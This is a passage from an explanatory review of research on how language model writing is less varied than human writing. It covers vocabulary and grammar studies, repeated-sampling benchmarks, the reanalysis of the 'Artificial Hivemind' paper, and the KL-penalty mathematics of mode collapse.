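Gude and colleagues analyzed grammar with the English Resource Grammar, a computer grammar that linguists built by hand. It labels every construction in a sentence and assigns each word a detailed grammatical type, such as a verb that takes a noun as its object. The *Times* journalists used a more diverse mix of constructions than any model, and the tuned models of 2025 used a less diverse mix than the base models of 2023. The journalists' writing barely changed between the two periods.

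The journalists relied more on proper names, measurements and clauses that report what someone said, while the tuned models preferred descriptive modifiers and trailing participle phrases such as "killing all on board". The models also varied their punctuation less, and GPT-4o used very few semicolons, em-dashes or quotations. The software analyzed the tuned models' sentences faster than the journalists'. For sentences of 36 to 40 tokens, it took an average of 30 seconds for the journalists' and 17 for GPT-4o's, which suggests that the longer machine sentences have a more regular structure.

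The trailing participle also appears in a much broader comparison. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) started with 12,000 human texts from six genres: academic writing, news, fiction, speech, blogs, and television and film scripts. They gave each model about 500 words of a text, asked for 500 more in the same style and tone, and compared the result with the author's next 500 words by counting 66 grammatical and rhetorical features.

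GPT-4o used present participle clauses 5.3 times as often as the human authors. It used nominalizations, which are nouns made from verbs or adjectives (such as "development"), 2.1 times as often, and the passive voice without a named agent about half as often. It overused some words far more, with "camaraderie" appearing at 162 times the human rate and "tapestry" at 155 times. A classifier using only the 66 features misclassified 4.2% of machine texts as human.

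These differences in average rates don't by themselves show that the models' texts vary less. A writer who uses many participles can still use them unevenly. The vocabulary figures come closer to showing sameness, because "tapestry" appeared in 23% of GPT-4o's texts and "amidst" in 27%, across genres where people seldom use either word.

A model could flatten style by writing every genre in one neutral manner, or by keeping genres distinct while making the texts within each genre more alike. Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues suggested that models blur genres, but the results from Ju and colleagues fit the second possibility better. They measured reading difficulty and four aspects of sentence structure in three genres, and Llama's text varied less than human text in 14 of the 15 combinations of measure and genre. The exception was the depth of the grammatical tree in ELI5 answers.

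On average, however, Llama's Wikipedia articles were harder to read than the originals and its ELI5 answers were easier, so the genres did not converge on a middle style. The models may have exaggerated each genre because the prompts specified a style. Some stylistic features still carry over across genres. Reinhart found that the tuned models kept their dense, noun-heavy prose even when the sample text was informal.

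### Conflicting results on vocabulary

Some studies find that models use a less varied vocabulary than people, and others find a more varied one. Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues joined all the news openings from each source, cut them into blocks of 1,000 tokens and calculated the type-token ratio of each block, counting inflections of a word as one type. The journalists scored higher than all six base models, even though the repetition penalty should have raised the models' scores.

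Kendro and colleagues, by contrast, found more lexical diversity in ChatGPT's essays than in people's. They collected 30 essays each from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4.5 and o4-mini at the default temperature. The essays answered a question from an English proficiency test about whether broad knowledge is better than specializing in one subject. As a group, the models scored higher than the 240 human writers on all six measures of diversity. GPT-4.5 and o4-mini repeated a word within 20 words about a third as often as people did.

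*Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* again found a human advantage, in a much larger comparison. It compared a collection of about 8 million words and punctuation marks from various models with a human collection of the same size.

| Study | Measure | Human text | Model text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues | Different words per 1,000, across news openings | 491 | 424–466 |
| Kendro and colleagues | Different words per 50, within an essay | 38–39 | 41–45 |
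| *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* | Different words in 8 million | 122,758 | 46,260 |
| Gude and colleagues, 2023 base models | Diversity of grammatical word types | Lower | Higher |
| Gude and colleagues, 2025 tuned models | Diversity of grammatical word types | Higher | Lower |

Text length does not explain the conflict. The 50-word windows correct for the greater length of the ChatGPT essays. GPT-4.5 wrote the shortest essays of the four models, averaging 350 words, but scored higher on this measure than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The two larger collections each contained 8 million words.

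Whether human or machine writing appears more varied can depend on the unit measured. Gude and colleagues reused the base models' paragraphs from the 2023 study, so the same texts have scores for both words and grammatical word types. The journalists used a greater variety of words, but the base models used a greater variety of grammatical word types. The base models also wrote more conversational particles and more pronouns such as "you" and "we" than the newer assistants did, so some of their extra variety probably came from drifting out of newspaper style into dialogue.

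The unit measured may also explain why newer models appear to be improving in one study and declining in another. In the essays, GPT-4.5 and o4-mini used more varied words than older ChatGPT models. In the news paragraphs, the 2025 models used less varied grammatical types than the 2023 ones. The same prose can show both patterns. For example, one of Llama 3's sentences in Reinhart's study lists "deforestation, habitat destruction, and pollution", which adds several new words but little new grammar.

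Another possible explanation is the span of text over which researchers count. A model can use many different words in each essay but few across a collection if the same words recur in every essay. If ten model essays all contain the same 200 different words, the whole collection has only 200. If ten people each use 130 different words, 80 shared by everyone and 50 used by no one else, their collection has 580. GPT-4o's frequent use of "tapestry" would have this effect, since an unusual word raises the variety of a single text but adds nothing new to the collection after its first appearance.

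The essay scores are consistent with this explanation. The 50-word score had a standard deviation of 0.6 to 0.8 among the essays of each ChatGPT model and 1.6 to 2.1 within each group of human writers. But each human group consisted of 30 people, while each set of model essays came from a single model, and the scores of 30 essays by one person might also vary fairly little. Kendro and colleagues did not pool the essays and count their combined vocabulary, which would have tested the explanation directly.

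Evidence from older models also suggests that passage length matters. In *Ranking Human and LLM Texts Using Locality Statistics*, Wang, Ding and He (2026) used a score that rises with the size of a text's vocabulary and the distance between repetitions of a token. They compared human writing with that of six early models, including the first ChatGPT, on Wikipedia articles, how-to guides, Reddit posts, peer reviews and research abstracts. Human text had the higher average score in almost every pairing, and the gap grew with passage length. Some models occasionally produced strings of numbers, which exaggerated the difference. Human scores also varied more from text to text, except for research abstracts, where human writing follows a strict format.

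Span can't be the whole explanation, because Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues also calculated MTLD, which typically covers fewer than 100 words at a time, and the journalists still scored higher. The journalists scored 96.5 and the largest LLaMA model scored 94.6, so the human advantage over the best base models was small on this measure.

Phrases show a clearer difference than single words. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* found that 11% of four-word sequences repeated an earlier one in its human collection of 8 million words, compared with 31% in its model collection. The phrase "one of the most" appeared 870 times in the human texts and 2,787 times in the models'. The difference remained when the study excluded items that occur only once, to remove misspellings. But the human texts were chosen at random rather than by topic, so a narrow range of prompts could account for some of the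 gap.

The same study compares *The Inner Life of an AI*, a memoir written by ChatGPT, with an excerpt of similar length from *The Education of Henry Adams*. About 24% of four-word sequences in the memoir repeated an earlier one, compared with 1% in the Adams excerpt. This comparison is weaker evidence about machine writing in general, because the memoir came from an early version of ChatGPT and Adams was a celebrated prose stylist.

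The choice of human writers may also have affected the results of the other studies. The *Times* employs professional journalists and editors. Kendro and colleagues recruited writers online for a flat fee, which they acknowledge may have encouraged people to finish quickly. Their writers with doctorates scored no higher than those who had only finished high school, so the task may have given skilled writers little reason to show their range. None of these studies compared the same model with both professional and casual writers on the same task.

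The studies also use different prompts and model versions, and the separate effect of each is unknown. Kendro and colleagues note that in earlier work, older ChatGPT models often scored below people on lexical diversity, while newer ones often scored above them. Overall, the evidence suggests that recent assistants can use more varied words than casual writers within a short essay, but that large collections of machine text contain fewer different words and more repeated phrases than collections of human writing.

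### Writing with a model's help

Many people use a model to revise their own drafts. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects style in more than 880,000 texts. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the paper in August 2026. Its experiment, in which models rewrote human texts, provides much stronger evidence than its analysis of how online writing changed over time.

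The researchers selected 1,000 stories from Reddit and 1,000 abstracts of computer science papers, all from before ChatGPT's release. They had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite them in response to neutral requests, such as to rephrase the text or correct its grammar. They scored each text's complexity by averaging five features: the type-token ratio, two other indices of vocabulary diversity, a measure of words that occur only once, and the average distance between grammatically linked words.

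According to the paper's abstract, rewriting reduced the variance of this score by 21% to 50%. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the typical distance from the average fell by less, about 11% to 29%. The paper's main results, which cover two of the prompts, vary more than the 21% to 50% range suggests. Of the twelve combinations of model, prompt and type of text, ten showed statistically significant falls in variance, of 18% to 51%. In another, the variance fell by 16%, which could be due to chance. In the last, Llama 3's grammar corrections to the scientific abstracts, it rose by 23%, which could also be due to chance.

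The comparison uses the same texts before and after rewriting, so the differences come from the rewriting and not from a change in authors or topics. Meaning changed little, as 87% of the rewritten texts had an embedding similarity above 0.95 with their originals. It is less certain that the models evened out only style, because the type-token ratio depends on text length, and making the texts more similar in length could also reduce the variance of the score.

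Rewriting also made it harder to infer an author's traits. Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers to predict traits such as age group, personality and political party from original texts, then applied them to rewritten ones. The classifiers' scores fell by 5 to 9 points on a 100-point scale but stayed above chance. The classifiers were trained only on the original texts, so the drop could mean that some clues had changed form rather than disappeared.

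The analysis over time covered 318,490 Reddit stories, 379,583 local news articles from the site Patch, and 80,238 abstracts from a scientific preprint repository. The researchers calculated the variance of the same five features for each month from January 2018. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, variance began to fall or fell faster in all three collections. Only the Patch articles showed a significant immediate drop. Variance among the abstracts had been falling for years before the release, and it then fell nearly three times as fast.

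The researchers next tested whether the share of texts a detector classified as machine-written helped predict later variance. It did for the abstracts and the Reddit stories, but not for Patch. The Reddit result is fragile because the statistical model used 20 monthly lags on only 83 months of data. Prediction is also weaker evidence than an experiment, since other changes on these sites after 2022 could have contributed.

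Average complexity rose over the same period, while the variance fell. Scimex, in *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026), reported that greater use of language models "continued to reduce the complexity of language", but only the variation in complexity between texts fell. The ChatGPT essays also had a higher average and a smaller spread.

Studies of ideas rather than wording have similar results. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies of people doing creative work with AI and found a small but statistically significant reduction in the diversity of meaning across users. The conference version, *Generative AI makes creative output more homogeneous* (2026), reports an effect of 0.334 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 63% of the AI-assisted results would be more homogeneous than the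 average result without AI.

Publication bias did not explain the increased similarity among users' work. PsyPost's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* reports the same effect outside the laboratory. A person's own work can still become more creative even as the work of many users becomes more alike.

### Why the comparisons don't identify a cause

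Differences between finished texts can have causes unrelated to how a model represents language. The journalists had the whole story when they wrote their opening paragraphs, whereas the models had only a headline and three words. Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues point out that a person in that position would also have to repeat the headline or invent details. The newer models avoid names, dates and quotations, which could therefore be a sensible response to missing facts. Gude and colleagues suggest that training against false statements caused this avoidance, but they did not test that explanation.

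The most similar models in the two *Times* studies were the base version of Mistral 7B and a later, tuned version, which are about the same size and come from the same company. Sentences of 15 tokens or fewer made up 38% of the base version's text but only 4% of the tuned version's. The model version, the tuning and the prompt all differed, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed to the drop.

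Model size alone seems to have little effect. Among the four original LLaMA models, the type-token ratio ranged only from 0.457 to 0.466, although the largest model has more than nine times as many parameters as the smallest. Reinhart and colleagues also found similar stylistic habits in the larger and smaller versions of each model they tested.

The study by Reinhart and colleagues comes closest to isolating the effect of tuning, because it includes base and tuned versions of the same Llama 3 models. The base versions used most of the important grammatical features at rates close to the human ones, while the tuned versions' rates differed much more. A simple classifier distinguished base Llama text from human text about 75% of the time, compared with roughly 93% to 98% for the tuned models. This suggests that tuning is a major source of the recognizable assistant style. But tuning includes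 several kinds of training, and Meta has not published enough detail for the researchers to say which of them changed the prose.

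## Repeated answers to the same prompt

To test whether a model would write much the same thing if asked again, researchers send one prompt many times to one or more models, starting a new conversation each time so that no answer can influence the next. They then measure how similar the answers are by comparing them in pairs, so fifty answers give 1,225 comparisons. Comparing finished texts with human prose shows how the two differ, but not how much a model's answers to the same prompt vary.

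Ratings on a fixed scale are the easiest answers to compare because researchers only have to count them. In *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), models rated emotions from 1 to 6 while answering as people from the United States, Mexico or Chile. The effective number of scale points they used was about 2.8 to 3.3, compared with 4.9 to 5.3 for real people. The study compared one model's repeated answers with answers from many different people, and a single person who answered the same question fifty times would probably be repetitive too. The result shows that a model is a poor substitute for a population. This also matters in everyday use, because a popular assistant answers millions of people.

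### Counting distinct answers

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) extended this kind of counting to longer answers. It used 100 prompts written to allow many good answers, such as requests for a riddle, a capital city in Africa or the roll of an imaginary die, and 1,000 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations that GPT-4o selected as likely to produce varied answers. Twenty models answered each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1.

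The researchers treated two answers as different only if a user who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names therefore count as one answer. They labeled 1,000 pairs of answers by this rule and trained a classifier on them. The classifier agreed with their labels on 79% of another 100 pairs, though an appendix gives the figure as 71%. Software then grouped equivalent answers among each model's ten and counted the groups. Because the classifier often disagrees with the human labels, the counts are more useful for ranking models than as exact totals.

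A second score, utility, combines variety with quality. It assumes that a user who has seen one answer asks for another with probability p, which the researchers set at 0.8. For k answers, the formula is:

utility = (1 − p) / (1 − pᵏ) × Σ pⁱ⁻¹ × uᵢ

Here uᵢ is the quality of answer i on a scale from 1 to 10, or zero if the answer repeats an earlier one. Ten different perfect answers score 10, while ten copies of one perfect answer score 2.24.

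| Model | Distinct answers out of 10 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 2.25 | 2.64 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |

The smallest models gave the largest number of distinct answers, but these were not always useful. Llama 3.2 1B gave more than twice as many distinct answers as GPT-4o and still had lower utility. Larger models often gave less varied answers than smaller ones from the same family, as with Gemma 2. Exceptions included GPT-4o, whose answers were slightly more varied than those of GPT-4o mini.

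Eight of the researchers answered the 100 handwritten prompts themselves to provide a human baseline. Asked for the best car to get in 2023, they named eight different cars, while GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five of the answers printed in the paper. Asked for a Fields Medal winner, they gave seven different names, while GPT-4o named Maryam Mirzakhani four times out of five. Overall, the eight people gave more varied answers than three leading models of the time did under ordinary repeated sampling.

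Zhang and colleagues consider this a low estimate of human variety, because all eight people worked or studied at the same institution. But the same people had designed the prompts to produce varied answers, and knowing the purpose of the test could have made their own answers more varied than usual. In a study by Wenger and Kenett, cited in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), models' answers to standard creativity tests were also more alike than people's, even after the researchers controlled for the structure of the answers.

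### The Artificial Hivemind

In *Artificial Hivemind*, the paper that includes the metaphors about time, Jiang and colleagues applied repeated sampling to real user requests. They took 100 queries from their Infinity-Chat collection and had people confirm that each was open-ended. More than 70 models answered the queries, and the main paper covers 25 of them in detail. Each model answered each query 50 times at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9. The researchers then used an embedding model to score the similarity of every pair of answers a model gave to the same query.

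The average similarity was above 0.8 for 79% of the combinations of model and query. Random pairs of answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Similarity also remained high with min-p, a truncation rule intended to increase variety.

Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. When asked for a description of some iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models produced exactly the same motto for a self-help page, though this is less surprising because they come from the same developer.

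Jiang and colleagues also pooled all the answers to each query and counted how many models had written the 50 most similar ones. The average was about eight. They concluded that models from different companies converge on similar ideas, and warned that people who rely on these models may come to think more alike.

### Reanalysis of the Hivemind evidence

In September 2026, Schaeffer and colleagues challenged the paper's description of the time metaphors and its use of the 0.8 threshold. They collected 750 new metaphors about time, 50 from each of 15 models made by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They had Claude Fable 5 read nearly all the answers and record what each one compared time to, rather than relying on embeddings. They did the same with 2,150 answers that Jiang's team had shared from 43 open-weight models.

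| Comparison | 15 newer models | 43 models from the original study |
|---|---|---|
| River | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| Second most common | 18.4% (sculptor) | 4.5% (thief) |
| Weaver | 13.6% | 3.3% |

The percentages for the newer models add up to more than 100 because one answer can contain several comparisons. The river was followed by many less common images, including trains, glaciers and candles, with no second cluster around the weaver. The original plot made the answers look simpler than they were because it reduced each embedding to two dimensions. In the new data, two dimensions captured only 25% to 41% of the variation, depending on the topic and the embedding model.

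The number of different comparisons in the newer sample overstates its variety, because 26 of the 37 never appeared in an answer that gave only one metaphor. The 132 answers that offered several metaphors all came from five of the 15 models. Among the 617 answers that gave only one, 85.1% used the river, and the effective number of comparisons was 1.86, slightly below the 2 that an even split between two comparisons would produce.

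Schaeffer and colleagues also tested 11 other topics, including love, travel and the internet. Answers from the same model were more alike on time than on any of these.

Schaeffer and colleagues criticize the 0.8 threshold for relying on a comparison with random pairs, which usually answer different prompts and so lack the shared topic and format that raise the similarity of answers to one prompt. They instead measured pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Of these pairs, 20% scored above 0.8 when Claude Fable 5 sorted the answers by idea, and 32% did when a clustering algorithm sorted them. A score above 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two answers contain the same idea.

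Some of the effect remains under this stricter comparison. In the min-p test, the only one for which Jiang's team reported figures for individual pairs, 61.2% of same-prompt pairs scored above 0.8, about two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. The true excess could be larger, because models wrote all the answers in the stricter comparison too, and a shared chatbot style may have raised the scores of pairs with different ideas.

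The count of eight models among the 50 most similar answers is harder to interpret. It would be 1 if every model wrote in its own distinct way and about 22 if the models were indistinguishable. Neither team knows what the count would be for 25 truly varied writers.

The reanalysis leaves the evidence that individual models repeat themselves largely intact. Across the 12 topics, answers from the same newer model had an average similarity of 0.805, in line with the original result. The dominance of the river metaphor is also well supported, since it appears in both sets of models. But the reanalysis undermines the claim of two clusters and the use of 0.8 as a sign of repeated ideas. In the current text of their paper, Jiang and colleagues describe the clusters more cautiously as "visually prominent regions" and acknowledge that the random pairs are "not a matched baseline".

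Neither team has a usable set of human answers, so it is unknown whether models vary less than people on these prompts. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, and people might choose it nearly as often as models do. The human comparisons in *NoveltyBench* and the creativity tests make a gap between models and people plausible, but they used different prompts.

The two teams also disagree about the remedy. Jiang and colleagues think changing the training is a crucial part of it, while Schaeffer and colleagues found that rewording the prompt was enough to raise embedding-based measures of variety.

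### Similar content in different forms

A single embedding score can't separate what answers say from how they say it. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used 25 measures of meaning, vocabulary, grammar, layout and style. To find out which measures match human judgment, they had eight people rate 90 pairs of answers from Infinity-Chat, with three raters per pair. The raters first judged overall similarity, and a day later judged meaning and form separately.

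Embedding similarity correlated moderately with raters' scores for similarity of meaning (rank correlation 0.417). Its correlation with their scores for similarity of form was 0.140, which could be due to chance. One pair of answers explaining what a linear graph is had an embedding similarity of 0.852, but the raters gave it 3 out of 5 for meaning and 1 out of 5 for form. The answers differed greatly in length and layout, and one contained an incorrect definition.

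A measure that uses the same embedding model but matches each sentence in one answer with the closest sentence in the other had a higher correlation with judged meaning (0.606). Whether both answers used lists correlated best with judged form (0.590). These figures are approximate because they come from only 90 pairs. The raters also agreed with one another much less about meaning than about form, which limits how closely any automatic measure could match their ratings of meaning.

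Qiu and colleagues then compared 18 models on 279 prompts, with at least 30 answers per model to each prompt. For every measure, they calculated the average distance between answers from the same model (D_within), between answers from different models (D_between) and between random answers to any prompt (D_random). They combined these in a score of similarity between models:

N = (D_random − D_between) / (D_random − D_within)

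A score of 1 means that answers from different models are as close as answers from the same model, and a score of 0 means they are as far apart as random pairs. Embedding distances were 0.101 within a model, 0.176 between models and 0.895 for random pairs, which gives a score of 0.905. The score for overlap in wording, measured with BLEU, was only 0.341. Models differed most in their use of stock openings such as "Great question!" (0.115) and stock closings such as offers of further help (0.101). The researchers conclude that models say similar things but word them differently.

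The high score for embeddings depends partly on the random pairs, which are again mostly answers to different prompts. Without the random pairs as a reference, answers from different models were about 74% farther apart than answers from the same model. The researchers treat N as a relative ranking of the measures and report the raw distances beside it.

One study compared 15 open-weight models from five families, with one release per family for each year from 2024 to 2026. Among the measures that changed significantly over time, answers from the same model became more alike on 17 of 22, while answers from different models became less alike on 14 of 21. For example, newer models varied less from answer to answer in how common their words were, but differed more from one another on this measure.

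Two measures of meaning give conflicting results on whether models are converging. The embedding distance between models fell by 10.0%, but the sentence-matching distance rose by 9.6%. Sentence matching agreed better with the human ratings, so the embedding result alone is weak evidence that models' ideas are converging. Greater consistency within a model isn't always a fault, since several of the measures concern layout and punctuation.

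Qiu and colleagues caution that they could not hold model size or architecture constant across releases, so the trends are descriptive and cannot be attributed to a single cause. They also used mostly small models, because collecting 30 or more answers per prompt from larger ones would have been costly. The largest commercial models may have changed differently.

### Character names in generated fiction

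Researchers can measure repetition in stories without embeddings by comparing character names, which either match or don't. For *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) collected 44,782 stories from 20 models in English, Spanish, French and German. Each story had to include five pictured items in a set order. They tested several ways of choosing names, including a baseline in which the model named its characters freely.

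The study's main measure is the collision probability, the chance that two characters picked at random from one model's stories have the same name. At baseline it averaged 7.3%, about what it would be if each model chose evenly among 14 names. This average excludes Llama 3.3 70B, which seldom named its characters. The probability ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5.4 Nano to 18.8% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. On average, more than a fifth of a model's characters had its most common name.

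Many models repeat some of the same names, though some repeated names are specific to one model. Elara, Elias and Leo were among the five most common names in all four languages, while Gemma 3 27B often used Tiber in its English stories. The popularity of names among parents does not fully explain the repetition. In three of the languages, none of the five most common names in the stories was among the five most common in the birth register. In French, Leo was the most common name in both, but it belonged to 16.6% of the characters and only 0.7% of the babies. Birth registers are an imperfect baseline, though, because novelists don't name characters in proportion to births.

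Banning a model's 20 most common names reduced the collision probability to about 1.6%, but other names became common, such as Hemlock in Gemma's output. The share of English names found in a US register of real names also fell, from 52% to 20%.

Mozo Quesada and colleagues had more success with a method that treats naming as a separate step. The model writes a story with placeholders and then proposes five sets of names, each with a probability. Software rejects sets containing names that the model has used too often and fills the placeholders from one of the remaining sets. The collision probability fell to 0.4%, and 44% of the English names were still in the register. Proposing several sets produced most of the improvement, even when the software didn't track earlier names. The method used 3.3 times as many tokens as the baseline.

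Three readers compared 44 pairs of stories without knowing which method produced each one, and showed no significant preference against the new method. One reader was an author of the paper, and the sample was too small to rule out a modest loss of quality. The gain in variety was also limited to names. Under a milder version of the method, the average embedding similarity between stories fell by only 0.013, and the researchers don't claim the plots became more varied.

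## What the mathematics of training predicts

A model could tell everyone the same coffee joke because its training failed to optimize the objective or because it succeeded. For reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, researchers can use a short formula for the best possible distribution of answers to show that, in many common settings, even perfect training would not produce varied answers.

### The best distribution under a KL penalty

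For a single prompt, let p_ref(y) be the reference model's probability of giving answer y, p(y) the same probability for the model in training, and R(y) the reward for that answer. The objective J is the average reward minus the penalty, and the coefficient β sets the penalty's strength:

J = Σ p(y) R(y) − β Σ p(y) ln( p(y) / p_ref(y) )

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models match and grows as they move apart. Four steps lead to the distribution that makes J as large as possible:

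1. Combine the two sums and take −β outside: J = −β Σ p(y) [ ln p(y) − ln p_ref(y) − R(y)/β ].
2. Write R(y)/β as the logarithm of exp(R(y)/β). The last two terms then become the logarithm of a single product, p_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β).
3. These products don't add up to 1, so divide each by their total, Z. Call the result p*(y). The objective is now J = −β Σ p(y) ln( p(y) / p*(y) ) + β ln Z.
4. Training can't change Z, and the remaining sum is the KL divergence between p and p*. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so J is largest when p = p*.

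The best distribution is therefore:

p*(y) = p_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

Each answer's final probability is its reference probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose three answers have reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.5. At β = 0.1, the multipliers are about 148, 1,097 and 148, and the final probabilities are 0.17, 0.76 and 0.07. The second answer's slightly higher reward has raised its probability from 30% to 76%. The effective number of answers, computed from Simpson's index, has fallen from 2.6 to 1.6.

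### How small reward gaps become large probability gaps

Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes Z:

p*(a) / p*(b) = p_ref(a) / p_ref(b) × exp( (R(a) − R(b)) / β )

Training multiplies the odds of the better answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the difference in reward, so even a small difference can change the odds a lot. The table gives this factor.

| Reward gap | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
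|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 22,000 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 7.4 | 490 million |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 148 | 5 × 10²¹ |

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses these ratios to argue that the solution to the standard objective often concentrates probability on a few answers. The paper describes β = 0.001 as a common setting. At that value, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by more than 10⁴³, so the best-scoring answer gets nearly all the probability.

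In the formula, an error in the reward model has the same effect as a real difference in quality. If a reward model scores two equally good jokes 0.80 and 0.82, the odds of the second joke relative to the first rise about sevenfold at β = 0.01. β is also meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

A stronger penalty doesn't necessarily produce an even distribution either. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example with two good answers, with rewards of 0.75 and 1. The reference model makes the lower-scoring answer about 6.7 times as likely as the other. The formula gives them equal probability only at β = 0.132. At β = 0.15, the lower-scoring answer is still more likely, by about 1.3 to 1. The higher-scoring answer is more likely by about 1.8 to 1 at β = 0.10, and by about 10 billion to 1 at β = 0.01. With many good answers,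 there is usually no single value of β that makes them all equally likely.

### Equal rewards preserve the reference model's imbalance

Reinforcement learning for math or code often gives every correct answer a reward of 1 and every wrong answer 0. Two correct answers then have the same reward, so the ratio between their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β.

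Suppose a reference model produces one correct solution 30% of the time, another correct solution 2% of the time, and a wrong answer the remaining 68%. At β = 0.1, the best distribution gives the first solution 93.7%, the second 6.3%, and the wrong answer 0.01%. The second solution's share has tripled, but the first is still 15 times as common.

Whether this counts as mode collapse depends on the target distribution. If the target is an even split between correct solutions, the trained model has collapsed, but the reference model was just as lopsided. If the target is the reference model's own mix of correct solutions, training has not caused collapse. GX-Chen and colleagues use a standard closer to the even split, since they call a distribution multimodal only if all high-reward answers have high probability.

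To test the prediction, researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to produce a random number, either 1 or 2. Either number, correctly formatted, earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. Across a range of penalty strengths and random seeds, all but one of the standard runs ended up producing only one number. In most, that number was 1, which the model produced more often before training.

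This is more collapse than the formula predicts. At the optimum, the model would keep its original ratio of 1s to 2s, so it would stop producing one number only if it had almost never produced that number before. The optimum also can't favor 2 over 1, so any run that settled on 2 had not reached the optimum. Something during training must have added to the original imbalance.

### Why reversing the KL penalty is not a cure

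KL divergence isn't symmetric. The usual penalty, reverse KL, averages the difference between the trained model and the reference model over the trained model's answers, while forward KL averages it over the reference model's answers. Researchers often call reverse KL "mode seeking" and forward KL "mass covering", which suggests that switching to forward KL would preserve variety.

GX-Chen and colleagues show that when data have two peaks, a sufficiently flexible distribution can match both under either reverse or forward KL. The intuition that reverse KL favors one peak while forward KL covers both comes from fitting a single bell curve to such data. GX-Chen and colleagues also prove that adding a forward KL penalty to a reward is not equivalent to minimizing forward KL toward a fixed target, so the penalty doesn't necessarily give the model forward KL's mass-covering behavior.

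The best distribution under a forward KL penalty has a different formula:

p*(y) = β × p_ref(y) / (Λ − R(y))

Here Λ is a number above the highest reward, with whatever value makes the probabilities add up to 1. Equal rewards again leave the reference model's ratios unchanged. For the three answers with rewards of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.5, the two penalties give these results:

| Penalty | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
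|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 17%, 76%, 7% | Almost 0%, almost 100%, almost 0% |
| Forward KL | 21%, 71%, 8% | 2%, 97%, 1% |

Forward KL concentrates the answers less sharply than reverse KL because its formula has no exponential, but a weak penalty concentrates them under either divergence. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) consider the choice of divergence more important. They argue that, by focusing on reverse KL, the field has overlooked other divergences that could preserve a model's ability to solve a problem within several attempts. The two positions are partly compatible, since the choice of divergence affects how much probability the lower-scoring answers keep.

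It can also be unclear which penalty a project applies. Tang and Munos (2025) warn in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that popular open-source training software may calculate the penalty's effect on the model incorrectly. The problem extends to published descriptions of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm that compares each sampled answer with others to the same prompt. GX-Chen and colleagues note that some GRPO projects may have used forward KL by accident.

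### Typicality bias

In preference training, the reward can come to include typicality bias, which is the raters' preference for familiar text. *Verbalized Sampling* traces this bias to psychological findings such as the mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like things they encounter often, and processing fluency, in which text that is easy to read seems truer and better.

The paper represents this bias by adding a term to the reward. The reference model's log-probability stands in for how typical an answer is, and α is the strength of the raters' preference:

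R(y) = R_true(y) + α ln p_ref(y)

In the formula for the best distribution, the extra term becomes exp( (α/β) × ln p_ref(y) ), which is p_ref(y) raised to the power α/β. Together with the p_ref(y) already in the formula, this gives:

p*(y) ∝ p_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp( R_true(y)/β )

The symbol ∝ means that the probabilities still need rescaling to add up to 1. Suppose three answers are equally good and α equals β, so the exponent is 2. Reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 then become 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105, as they would at a temperature of 0.5. The effective number of answers falls from 2.6 to 2.0.

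Typicality bias therefore magnifies an existing imbalance in probabilities that equal, unbiased rewards would only preserve. It can't create an imbalance between equally likely responses, because equal probabilities remain equal when raised to the same power.

An entropy bonus, an extra reward for spreading probability widely, lowers the exponent. GX-Chen and colleagues show that a bonus of strength η changes the reference model's exponent from 1 to β/(β + η). With both effects present, the exponent is (β + α)/(β + η), so a bonus equal to α would cancel the sharpening. It would also weaken the influence of the true reward, which could make bad answers more likely.

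### Evidence that raters favor typical text

*Verbalized Sampling* tested for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. The researchers selected 6,874 pairs of answers that shared a prompt and a correctness rating. They measured how likely each answer was under two large base models and fitted a statistical model to predict which answer in each pair had the higher helpfulness rating.

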